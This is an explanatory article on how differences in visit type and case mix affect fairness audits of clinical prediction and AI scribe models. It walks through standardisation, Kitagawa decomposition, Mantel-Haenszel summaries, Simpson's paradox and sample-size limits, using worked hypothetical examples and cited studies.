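# Case mix in audits of healthcare algorithms: separating the effect of visit type from the effect of the model

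## What an audit compares, and why the kind of visit matters

Hospitals and clinics use algorithms to estimate which patients are likely to die, suggest diagnoses, write up consultations and choose who gets extra care. An audit checks whether such an algorithm works equally well for different groups of patients, such as groups that differ by race, sex, age, language or insurance. The auditor runs the model on past cases with known outcomes, computes a performance measure for each group (a number that summarises how often or how badly the model errs) and compares the results.

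An audit may find more errors for one group than another because the model does worse on that group's cases than on similar cases from the other group, or because the groups have different kinds of cases. Suppose one group mostly attends the emergency department, another mostly attends routine check-ups, and emergency cases are harder to get right. The first group will then have more errors overall, even if the model does equally well for both groups at any given kind of visit.

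### The comparison and its measures

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this procedure a disaggregated evaluation. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that also covers procedures and documentation. Medical papers use the word more loosely. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, for example, use "fairness audit" for a table of results by patient group. Their model uses data from a patient's first six hours in intensive care to estimate the chance of death in hospital within 30 days. They tested it on 9,806 patients kept out of the training data and broke the results down by race, sex, age and type of intensive care unit.

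The simplest measures apply to a model that gives a yes-or-no answer. In a hypothetical example, a model reads the records of 1,000 visits and flags those where it detects a certain condition, which 100 of the patients actually have.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model marks negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

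Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model marks positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it marks negative, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive marks that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%. The false omission rate is the share of negative marks that are wrong, 20 of 830, or 2.4%. The last two measures matter most to a clinician who sees only the model's output, while sensitivity matters more to a patient with the condition.

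Many models give a probability instead, and auditors assess these using calibration and AUC. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. AUC, also written as AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. A model can rank patients well and still overestimate every risk, so neither measure can replace the other.

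The intensive care audit used both AUC and calibration. AUC was 0.897 overall and ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across racial groups. For calibration, Ismukhamedova and colleagues subtracted the observed death rate from the average predicted risk. Among Black patients, 7.7% of whom died, the average predicted risk was 2.4 percentage points too high. Among patients of other or unknown race, it was 3.0 points too low. The researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before any use of the model, but described the results as exploratory.

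Audits as full as this one are still uncommon in some fields. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review, recommends reporting AUC-type measures and calibration for each patient group, along with the group's size. Only one of the studies it covers reported all of this.

### Case mix

Case mix is the make-up of a patient group by visit type, condition, severity and anything else that affects how hard its cases are. Visit type matters most here. It is the kind of clinical encounter, such as an emergency visit, a psychiatry appointment or a telephone follow-up with a nurse. Setting, specialty, provider or purpose can each define a visit type.

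Adjusting for case mix is much older than healthcare algorithms. A hospital that admits the sickest patients will have more deaths than its neighbours even if its care is excellent, so analysts who compare hospitals first estimate how many deaths to expect from the patients' ages, diagnoses and severity, then compare the actual count with that estimate. Intensive care uses severity scores such as SAPS-II and APACHE-II, which Ismukhamedova and colleagues say were developed to describe cohorts rather than to predict one person's outcome. The adjustment has always been difficult because patients and care do not vary independently. Kung, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Approaches to Characterizing Disparate Care by Race, Ethnicity, and Insurance*, note that American safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor and uninsured people, see sicker patients and have fewer resources. A high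 death rate at such a hospital could reflect either the patients' severity or the lack of resources.

Audits of algorithms face the same difficulty as comparisons of hospitals. The best-known audit in healthcare, by Obermeyer and colleagues, dealt with part of it by comparing Black and white patients of similar health. It examined a system that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The system gave the Black patients lower risk scores because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and less money had been spent on their care. Since the comparison held health roughly fixed, a difference in health could not explain the gap in scores. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* repeats Obermeyer and colleagues' estimate that a correction would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

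Whether an auditor should hold visit type fixed in the same way depends on why it differs between groups. A confounder is a variable tied to both group and model error that can create a gap the model does not cause. Barocas and colleagues give an example from face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people. But the institute also noted that the time between the two photographs being matched differed between the groups, which may have caused the gap.

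A mediator lies on the path from group membership to the outcome. In another of their examples, which comes close to this, a system does worse for one gender because it handles badly certain hairstyles that are more common in that gender. They think it reasonable to attribute that gap to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is not a coincidence, although an auditor still needs to know about the hairstyles to find the cause. Visit type can play either role. It is a mediator when unequal access to care determines which visits people get.

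### How much visits differ between groups

Differences in the use of care are large, at least in the United States, where most of the figures come from. Cairns, Ashman and Kang estimated in *Emergency Department Visit Rates by Selected Characteristics* (2024) that Black people made 91 emergency department visits per 100 people in 2022, compared with 45 for White people and 41 for Hispanic people. The range was wider by insurance, with 99 visits per 100 people on Medicaid and similar public programmes, which are mainly for those on low incomes, and 21 per 100 people with private insurance. The survey had to estimate missing data on race for about a sixth of visits, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a twofold difference would probably remain with better records.

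Some of this persists when everyone belongs to the same health system. Berger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Utilization by Race, Ethnicity, Language, and Medicaid Status*, studied two million members of one Californian plan, which assigns every member a primary care doctor. Members aged 25 to 64 on Medicaid were still about twice as likely as others to visit an emergency department during 2019, though they also paid no fee for the visit, while most other members did. Language mattered less, and the direction of its effect varied between groups. Among Hispanic, Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese members under 65, those who preferred a language other than English were 10–20% less likely to visit, whereas among White and South Asian members aged 45 to 64 they were at least 10% more likely.

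Specialist care shows the opposite pattern to emergency care. PNHP, an American doctors' advocacy group, summarises a study of 132,423 adults in which Black people had lower visit rates than White people in 23 of 29 specialties, after adjustment for age. Their rate was 27% of the White rate in dermatology and 55% in general surgery. Among adolescents, 21.9% of Black and 31.7% of White respondents had any mental health visit in a year, according to the adjusted figures in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Mental Health Service Use Among Adolescents*. Specialist use also differs by insurance among children with asthma. *Health Insurance Type and Outpatient Specialist Care Among Children With Asthma* reports that 17.8% of those on Medicaid and 30.1% of those with private cover saw a specialist.

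For an audit, though, the number of visits matters less than the proportions. If a group made half as many visits of every kind, its case mix by visit type would be unchanged. The best evidence on proportions concerns language. In *Specialty Care Utilization Among Adults with Limited English Proficiency*, Himmelstein, Cai and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2018 to compare adults who answered a national survey in English with adults who answered in another language. After adjustment for age, sex and self-reported health, those who answered in another language made 76% as many primary care visits as those who answered in English, but only 41% as many visits to medical subspecialists and 43% as many to psychiatrists. Their ratio of primary care visits to subspecialist visits was therefore nearly twice as high. Differences in illness do not seem to account for all of this, because even among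 people who already had chronic obstructive lung disease, those with limited English saw lung specialists only 41% as often as English speakers did.

Remote care is more complicated, and an auditor who treats "telehealth" as one visit type would miss differences in who uses it, for what, and by which medium. *Explaining Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Telehealth Use with Different Levels of English Proficiency* (Yoo, Hong and Choi, 2025) found that in California in 2021–22, 43.9% of adults with limited English had used telehealth, against 53.5% of other adults. But Epic Research's *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized* found that telehealth's share of primary care visits was consistently higher for patients who prefer a language other than English. The two findings are compatible because the first counts people across all kinds of care and the second counts visits within primary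 care. Among telehealth users in the California survey, people with limited English were less likely to have used it for mental health (10.9% against 15.8%) and more likely to have used it for acute problems such as flu or infections (28.7% against 25.3%). A meta-analysis, *Virtual Care Among Adults Facing Language Barriers*, found that the odds of a remote visit being by video rather than telephone were about a third lower for adults with a language barrier.

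Where people get care also varies by sex and location. Mykyta and Weeks (2026) report in *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older* that 82.2% of American women and 72.6% of men named a doctor's office or health centre as their usual source of care in 2024. Patients in the same region also use different hospitals. Kung and colleagues calculate that in an average US hospital market, about a quarter of Black patients in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people, would have to switch hospitals for Black patients to be spread evenly.

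### Why some visits are harder for a model

The kind of visit matters because models do better at some visits than others, and one reason is language. A model that works from speech or text depends on what people say, which varies with the kind of visit. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, lists word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health settings and 71% for emergency department notes. These rates come from different studies of different systems, so the settings can't be ranked precisely from them, but the range is very wide. The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* gives a more direct account from British general practitioners who use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of 141 users, 38% saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and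 35% saw more with complex medical histories. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a cardiology clinic found a scribe well suited to follow-up visits, where the vocabulary is predictable, although even there the software once turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care.

Outcomes are often harder to predict for sicker patients too. In the intensive care audit, AUC was 0.924 in the cardiovascular unit, where 3.0% of patients died, and 0.867 in the medical unit, where 16.7% did. It fell from 0.955 in patients under 50 to 0.853 in those aged 80 or over. Severity doesn't explain every difference, however. Patients of other or unknown race also had a death rate of 16.7%, yet the model's AUC was higher for them than for any other racial group. The task itself can also be harder for some patients. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of how well language models name the diagnoses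 made at an emergency visit, found roughly similar scores across race, sex and language but lower scores for older patients. Older patients averaged 1.72 diagnoses per visit, against 1.42 for the youngest, and a longer list is harder to match exactly.

Finally, a model learns less about visits that are rare or sparsely recorded in its training data. There is little direct evidence of this by visit type, and the nearest examples concern groups of patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes an asthma model whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, which explained part of the difference in error rates. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* describes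 a model with an AUC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, and suggests the smaller number of Black patients in the training data as a plausible cause.

### Would the gap remain if the groups attended the same visits?

The intensive care model's AUC varied nearly twice as much between types of unit as between racial groups, so an auditor should at least ask whether the racial differences are really differences between units. The published table reports race and unit type separately, so it can't answer this question for AUC, but it gives a partial answer for calibration. A group's overall calibration gap is an average of its gaps in each type of unit. No type of unit had an overall gap as large as the one for Black patients, or as far below zero as the one for patients of other or unknown race. Chance aside, the mix of units alone cannot have produced either figure. Either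 the model worked differently for these patients, or their illnesses differed in some way that unit type does not capture, or both.

Barocas and colleagues consider it most conclusive to report each group's results separately at each value of the other factors, which here means comparing the groups within each visit type. But according to *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a subgroup audit can identify where to investigate but does not by itself establish that a model caused a disparity.

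Comparing groups on the same kind of visit may also be the wrong comparison. The US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a difference in access or treatment between racial or ethnic groups that the patients' underlying health does not justify (cited in Wang, Shi and colleagues, *Race/Ethnicity, insurance, income and access to care*, 2013). A comparison within emergency visits seems fair to the model and to the patients if one group has more of these visits because it has more emergencies. But if the group has more of them because its members could not get an appointment anywhere else, the extra errors still fall on them, and the comparison would not count those errors.

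## Calculating how much of a gap comes from visit mix

To compare groups within visit types, an auditor needs to know each patient's group, the type of visit and whether the model was right. The same information is enough to calculate how much of a gap comes from case mix.

Suppose a model screens visit records for a condition, and an auditor compares its miss rate in two patient groups, A and B. The miss rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model marks negative, or 100% minus sensitivity. There are two visit types, primary care and psychiatry. Each is a stratum, a category within which the auditor compares the groups. All figures for this model are hypothetical.

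### Tabulating shares and miss rates

The auditor starts by tabulating each group's share of visits in each stratum and its miss rate there.

| | A: share of visits | A: miss rate | B: share of visits | B: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 80% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Psychiatry | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| All visits | 100% | 14% | 100% | 22% |

The shares and the rates must cover the same visits. A miss rate covers only patients who have the condition, so "visits" here means visits by those patients. Shares of all visits would give the wrong total if the condition were more common in psychiatry than in primary care.

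A group's pooled rate is the average of its rates in the strata, weighted by its shares. If $s_{A,k}$ is the share of group A's visits in stratum $k$ and $r_{A,k}$ is its miss rate there, the pooled rate is

$$R_A = \sum_k s_{A,k}\, r_{A,k}$$

For group A this is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, and for group B it is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. The pooled gap, the difference between the groups across all visits, is 8 percentage points. The within-stratum gap, the difference between the groups within one visit type, is zero for both visit types, so all 8 points come from the mix of visits.

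This doesn't rule out a problem with the model, because the gap also depends on the model's higher miss rate in psychiatry. If it missed 10% of cases there too, both groups would have a pooled rate of 10%. Psychiatry cases may be inherently harder to recognise, or the developers may have trained the model on too few of them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that balancing the groups on a factor such as visit type does not necessarily distinguish these explanations.

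### Comparing the groups within each visit type

In a second example, the visits are the same, but the model also does worse for group B within each visit type. It misses 12% of B's cases in primary care and 33% in psychiatry. B's pooled rate is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 33% = 24.6%, so the pooled gap is 10.6 points. The gap is only 2 points within primary care and 3 points within psychiatry.

An auditor should report these two gaps before trying to summarise them. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) quotes the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa's warning that no single summary statistic can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. That comparison is easy to read with two strata, but most readers will also want a summary if there are thirty, some of them tiny.

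Some audits hold one factor fixed at a time. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a vendor's audit of software for prior authorisation, the process by which an insurer approves a treatment in advance. Alongside its main analysis, which adjusted for several factors together, the vendor ran regressions that each included the patient characteristic of interest and one other factor, such as age or the protocol under review. It used these to check whether a single factor was driving a disparity, not as final judgments of fairness. Similarly, a comparison by visit type alone can help show whether visit type is driving a gap, but it can't settle whether the model is fair, because other differences between the groups' patients remain.

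### Standardising to a common mix

Standardisation recalculates a group's error rate as if the group had a chosen reference mix of visits. Keiding and Clayton describe how the actuary F. G. P. Neison objected in 1844 to comparing districts by average age at death, because their populations had different ages. He proposed calculating what each district's average would have been if it had the same age distribution as the metropolis.

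Statisticians call this direct standardisation. If $s^{*}_k$ is the share of stratum $k$ in the reference mix, group B's standardised rate is

$$R_B^{*} = \sum_k s^{*}_k\, r_{B,k}$$

The auditor repeats the calculation for group A with the same reference mix and subtracts one result from the other. In the second example, three natural choices of reference mix give three different answers.

| Reference mix (primary care / psychiatry) | A's standardised rate | B's standardised rate | Remaining gap |
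|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix (80/20) | 14.0% | 16.2% | 2.2 points |
| Average of the two (60/40) | 18.0% | 20.4% | 2.4 points |
| B's mix (40/60) | 22.0% | 24.6% | 2.6 points |

The answers differ because B's disadvantage is larger in psychiatry than in primary care, and the 3-point psychiatry gap gets a weight of 20% when A's mix is the reference and 60% when B's is. If B did worse by the same amount in both strata, every reference mix would leave the same gap.

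The choice of mix also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Using B's own mix shows how many fewer misses B's patients would have if the model worked as well for them on each type of visit as it does for A's patients, which is 26 fewer per 1,000 visits. Using A's mix shows how large the gap would be if B's patients had the same mix of visits as A's. B's mix seems better for measuring harm to B's actual patients. But an audit that compares five or six groups with each other needs one reference mix for all of them, such as the mix of all patients together. Otherwise a difference between two standardised rates could again come from a difference in mix.

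Indirect standardisation works even when the auditor knows only a group's total number of misses and not how they divide between visit types. The auditor applies A's miss rates to B's visits, which gives an expected rate of 22%, and divides B's actual rate by it. The result, 24.6 / 22, is 1.12, so B has 12% more misses than it would have at A's rates. However, each group's ratio depends on its own visit mix, so the ratios for groups B and C are not strictly comparable. For this reason the statistician Udny Yule, whose 1934 review Keiding and Clayton discuss, called indirect standardisation "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

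Standardisation removes only the differences that the strata capture. Keiding and Clayton give an example that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors he studied died. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted 301 deaths, which suggested that medicine was an unhealthy profession. But the doctors spent about four fifths of those years in Copenhagen and provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside, he expected 392 deaths, and the doctors now looked healthier than their neighbours. An audit result can also reverse if the auditor divides the visits more finely, so the choice of visit categories needs justification.

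### Splitting the gap in two

Standardisation shows how much of the gap remains at a common mix. An auditor may also want to say how much came from the mix in the first place. Kitagawa published a formula for this in 1955, for differences in death rates and similar measures. Applied to the two patient groups, it is

$$R_B - R_A = \sum_k (s_{B,k} - s_{A,k})\,\frac{r_{A,k} + r_{B,k}}{2} \;+\; \sum_k \frac{s_{A,k} + s_{B,k}}{2}\,(r_{B,k} - r_{A,k})$$

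The first sum is the mix component, the part of the pooled gap that comes from the groups' different shares of each visit type. It multiplies each difference in shares by the average of the two groups' miss rates for that visit type. The second sum is the within-stratum component, which multiplies each within-stratum gap by the average of the two groups' shares.

In the second example, B's share of primary care visits is 40 points lower than A's, and the average miss rate there is 11%, which contributes −4.4 points to the gap. B's share of psychiatry visits is 40 points higher, and the average miss rate there is 31.5%, which contributes 12.6 points. The mix component is the sum of these, 8.2 points. The within-stratum component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points. The total gap is 10.6 points, and visit mix accounts for about three quarters of it.

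The 2.4 points also appear in the average-mix row of the table of reference mixes. The two figures always match because, as *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) points out for death rates, Kitagawa's rate component equals the difference between standardised rates when the standard is the average of the two populations' structures.

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version. With group A as the baseline, the different mix alone would add 8.0 points and the different miss rates alone would add 2.2. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction that arises because B's extra visits are in psychiatry, where its disadvantage is larger. The two-part formula splits this interaction equally between the two components. Researchers can use one version to check the other. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the three-part version for its main results on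 changes in the labour market and finds a consistent pattern with the two-part version.

Economists usually know the method in a later, more general form. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published ways to split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics translate into pay. They used regression, which can handle continuous variables such as age or years of schooling as well as categories. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is the special case in which the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regressions are ordinary linear ones. They also note that the special case is practical because it needs only shares and rates. A hospital could therefore give an outside auditor one small table and keep the patient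 records private, provided no cell in the table was small enough to identify someone.

The formula works for any measure that is an average over visits. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, which applies it to breast cancer survival in Danish regions, explains that it can be used whenever a quantity is calculated by multiplying each category's share by its rate and adding up the results. Miss rates and overall error rates meet this condition, but AUC does not, because it compares pairs of patients who may come from different strata.

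*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies a related split to the performance of prediction models. One model predicted whether patients of a large safety-net hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% among general patients and 53% among patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the patients' characteristics, mainly their diagnoses, and less came from a different relationship between those characteristics and readmission. Another model predicted whether people had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relationship between characteristics and coverage was different, especially for income. The two drops are almost the same size, so an auditor who saw only the overall accuracy could not have told that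 their causes differed.

A split of this kind is arithmetic and doesn't explain what causes the gap. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths of women and men, and cautions that the result does not by itself identify any mechanism. Similarly, a mix component of 8.2 points shows that B's visits are concentrated in the visit types where the model does badly, but not why B's patients have those visits or why the model does badly on them.

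### When the choice of reference changes the conclusion

In the second example, the choice of reference makes little difference, since the within-stratum component is between 2.2 and 2.6 points whichever reference the auditor chooses. The choice can matter more in other data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often changing the reference group reverses the sign of a component, so that a factor seems to widen a gap with one reference and narrow it with the other. The researchers formed 139 subsets of intensive care patients' records and split the difference in death rates between men and women in each subset, using each sex in turn as the reference. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a large pretrained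 model, 76 subsets had a reversal, and 19 of these were significant.

In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when women were the reference group, but subtracted 0.7 points when men were, though the 0.7 was not distinguishable from zero.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions. They object to averaging the two, as Kitagawa's two-part formula in effect does (8.2 is the average of 8.0 and 8.4), because averaging a positive and a negative number hides the disagreement. The objection is sound, but with only a few visit types an auditor can see whether it applies. With two types, the mix component is the difference in psychiatry's share multiplied by the extra difficulty of psychiatry, which gives 0.4 × 20 = 8.0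 points at A's miss rates and 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 at B's. The two results can have opposite signs only if psychiatry is the harder visit type for one group and the easier one for the other.

Similarly, the within-stratum component can change sign with the choice of visit mix only if B does worse than A in one stratum and better in another. Suppose the model's miss rate were 3 points higher for B than for A in primary care and 3 points lower in psychiatry. The within-stratum component would then show B as 1.8 points worse off using A's visit mix and 0.6 points better off using B's. Neither figure describes the model well, so the auditor should report the two strata separately.

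### The Mantel-Haenszel summary

Standardisation weights each stratum by its share of a chosen patient population, so the result can be unstable if a heavily weighted stratum contains only a few patients from one group. In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel proposed a summary that gives the most weight to the strata with the most information. They designed it for studies that compare people with and without a disease, but it also works for misses.

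Suppose that each group in the second example has 1,000 visits.

| | B: missed | B: detected | A: missed | A: detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 48 | 352 | 80 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Psychiatry | 198 | 402 | 60 | 140 | 800 |

The method uses odds, meaning the number of misses divided by the number of detections. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be B's missed and detected cases in stratum $k$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ be A's, and $n_k$ be the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is

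$$OR_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

In the example, this is (28.8 + 34.65) / (23.47 + 30.15), or 1.18, so B's odds of a miss within a visit type are about 18% higher than A's. If the auditor ignored visit type and added the two rows together, the odds ratio would be 2.0.

A version for differences in percentage points weights each within-stratum gap by the product of the two groups' visit counts divided by their sum. Keiding and Clayton trace it to a 1954 paper by William Cochran. Primary care gets a weight of 800 × 400 / 1,200 = 267 and psychiatry gets 200 × 600 / 800 = 150. The weighted average gap is 2.4 points, close to the standardised gaps. A stratum with 1,000 visits from A and 10 from B would get a weight of only about 10, because so few visits from B provide little information about the gap.

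Mantel and Haenszel noted that an analyst could weight strata by precision or by importance. Their own weights roughly reflect precision, so the summary odds ratio doesn't describe any actual population of patients, and it can give little weight to a clinic that matters a lot to the smaller group. It is also hard to interpret when the odds ratios differ widely between strata, but in this example they are close, at 1.23 in primary care and 1.15 in psychiatry.

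The most useful part of the method is its significance test, which combines all the strata to check whether B does worse than A by more than chance would explain. If the model had the same miss rate for both groups within each visit type, we would expect it to miss about 236 of B's cases. It missed 246. The excess of 9.8 is 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. A thousand visits per group are therefore too few to establish the within-stratum gap in this example. With ten times as many visits and the same rates, the excess would be about four standard errors, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

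### When equal pooled rates hide a gap

The mix of visits can also hide a difference in miss rates. In a third example, 95% of group B's visits are in primary care and 5% are in psychiatry, and the model misses 13% of the group's cases in primary care and 33% in psychiatry. As before, 80% of group A's visits are in primary care and 20% are in psychiatry, and the model misses 10% of the group's cases in primary care and 30% in psychiatry.

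B's pooled rate is 0.95 × 13% + 0.05 × 33% = 14.0%, the same as A's, but B does worse by 3 points in each visit type. Kitagawa's formula gives a mix component of −3 points and a within-stratum component of +3 points, which cancel. An auditor who stratified only after finding a pooled gap would miss this problem, so comparing rates within visit types is worthwhile even when the pooled rates look equal.

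This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that is present within each subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. Bickel and colleagues (1975) found no comparable pattern against women within departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hard to get into. A table in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) shows this for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of men and 30% of women, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall rates become 39% for men and 43% for women when standardised to the six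 departments' combined applicants.

Bhadane and colleagues explain that the statistician William Kruskal objected to the Berkeley analysis because a comparison within departments can mislead if something else affects both which department people apply to and whether they get in.

Edward Simpson had made a related point in the 1951 paper that gave the paradox its name. Keiding and Clayton describe his example, a table in which two variables are associated within each stratum but not overall, as in the third example here. If the variables are a medical treatment and recovery, and the strata are men and women, the figures within strata correctly show that the treatment has an effect. But the same numbers could describe a pack of cards that a baby has played with, where the variables are colour (red or black) and rank (court or plain), and the strata are clean and dirty cards. The baby liked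 red cards and court cards best, so these got dirtier. In this case the overall table is the right one, because colour and rank are unrelated in a full pack and are associated within strata only because both affect how dirty a card gets.

Comparing groups A and B within one visit type could be misleading. If a patient's group and the severity of the illness both affect which clinic the patient reaches, A's and B's patients in the same clinic may differ in severity even if the two groups are equally ill overall. That difference could create or hide a gap in the model's results for that clinic.

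## Choosing visit categories and judging small numbers

Hospital records give an auditor of a healthcare model at least seven ways to sort the same visits, and the choice can change the result. The doctors Westergaard studied looked unhealthy until he separated Copenhagen and the towns from the countryside.

| Way of sorting visits | Example strata | Why model error might vary |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Emergency department, ward, clinic | Noise, haste, sicker patients |
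| Specialty | Cardiology, psychiatry | Different vocabulary, different reliance on tests |
| Provider type | Doctor, nurse, therapist | Different styles of note |
| New or follow-up | First visit, repeat visit | Repeat visits refer to records the model may lack |
| In person or remote | Clinic, video, telephone | Sound quality, no physical examination |
| Reason for visit | Chest pain, medication review | Some problems are harder to recognise |
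| Acuity (urgency) | Elective, emergency | Less stable patients, sparser records |

### Which categories can create a gap

A category can account for a gap only if the groups' visits are distributed differently across its strata and the model's error rate differs between those strata. Suppose telephone visits make up 30% of group A's visits and 50% of group B's, and the model's error rate is 4 percentage points higher by telephone than in person. The difference in telephone use then explains 20% × 4 = 0.8 points, so most of a 5-point gap would have to come from something else.

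The error rates must differ between strata within each group. If group B's patients make most of the telephone visits and the model does worse for group B in every type of visit, telephone visits will have a higher error rate in the combined figures even if the telephone makes no difference.

The answer also depends on the performance measure. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension* reports an AUC of 0.858 for 8,613 elective operations and 0.825 for 1,591 emergency ones, but sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity about 50% in both. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It detected 59% of them in images taken from back to front and 46% in those taken from front to back, which magnify the heart. Accuracy hardly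 differed, at 89% and 87%.

The evidence on specialty is weaker. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists rated notes that AI scribes wrote from acted consultations. Average quality ranged from 32 out of 50 in cardiology to about 41 in neurology, but with only 82 ratings, chance alone would produce differences this large about 9% of the time. The specialists thought the scribes were better suited to new patients than to follow-ups. The cardiology clinic that praised its scribe for follow-up visits had the opposite impression, so an auditor shouldn't assume which kind of visit is harder.

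A difference between specialties can also come from a few individual doctors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian pilot in which doctors changed a median of 8.3% of the scribe's words in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). The otolaryngology figure comes from 21 notes by at most three doctors, and doctors' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The otolaryngologists also gave a perfect quality score to all 26 notes they rated, so they may simply edit more than other doctors.

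### Coarse and fine categories

Broad categories can hide a difference in mix. Suppose an auditor combines psychiatry and dermatology as "specialist care", and the model misses 30% of cases in psychiatry and 10% in dermatology for both groups. If psychiatry makes up 25% of A's specialist visits and 75% of B's, the miss rate in specialist care is 15% for A and 25% for B. This 10-point gap within the stratum comes entirely from the mix of psychiatry and dermatology visits.

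Narrower categories avoid this problem but soon leave too few patients in each. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. One sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, 8 had fewer than 10 admissions. Dividing each combination into six visit types would give 192 cells, averaging 26 admissions each.

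Even a large stratum can contain few cases for estimating sensitivity, which depends only on patients who have the outcome. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* covers 37,574 elective admissions, but only 158 of these patients died. A group that made up 5% of the admissions and died at the average rate would contribute about 8 deaths.

The comparison also needs overlap, meaning that both groups have enough patients in a stratum. Auditors disagree about how many are enough. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including 30 positive and 30 negative cases. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* counts a single case from each group as overlap. When a stratum has too few patients, an auditor can merge it with a clinically similar one or leave it out, but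 should report what share of each group's visits this affects. If only one group attends a clinic, leaving out that clinic's visits could remove most of the model's errors for that group.

### What 30, 300 and 3,000 cases can show

If a model misses a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the standard error of the miss rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. For a gap between two groups with $n$ cases each and similar miss rates, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of one group's miss rate. The table uses a miss rate of 30%, group A's rate in psychiatry in the earlier hypothetical examples. The last column gives the smallest gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

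| Cases per group | 95% interval for the miss rate | Margin of error on the gap | Smallest gap detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% to 46% | ±23 points | 33 points |
| 300 | 25% to 35% | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 3,000 | 28% to 32% | ±2 points | 3.3 points |

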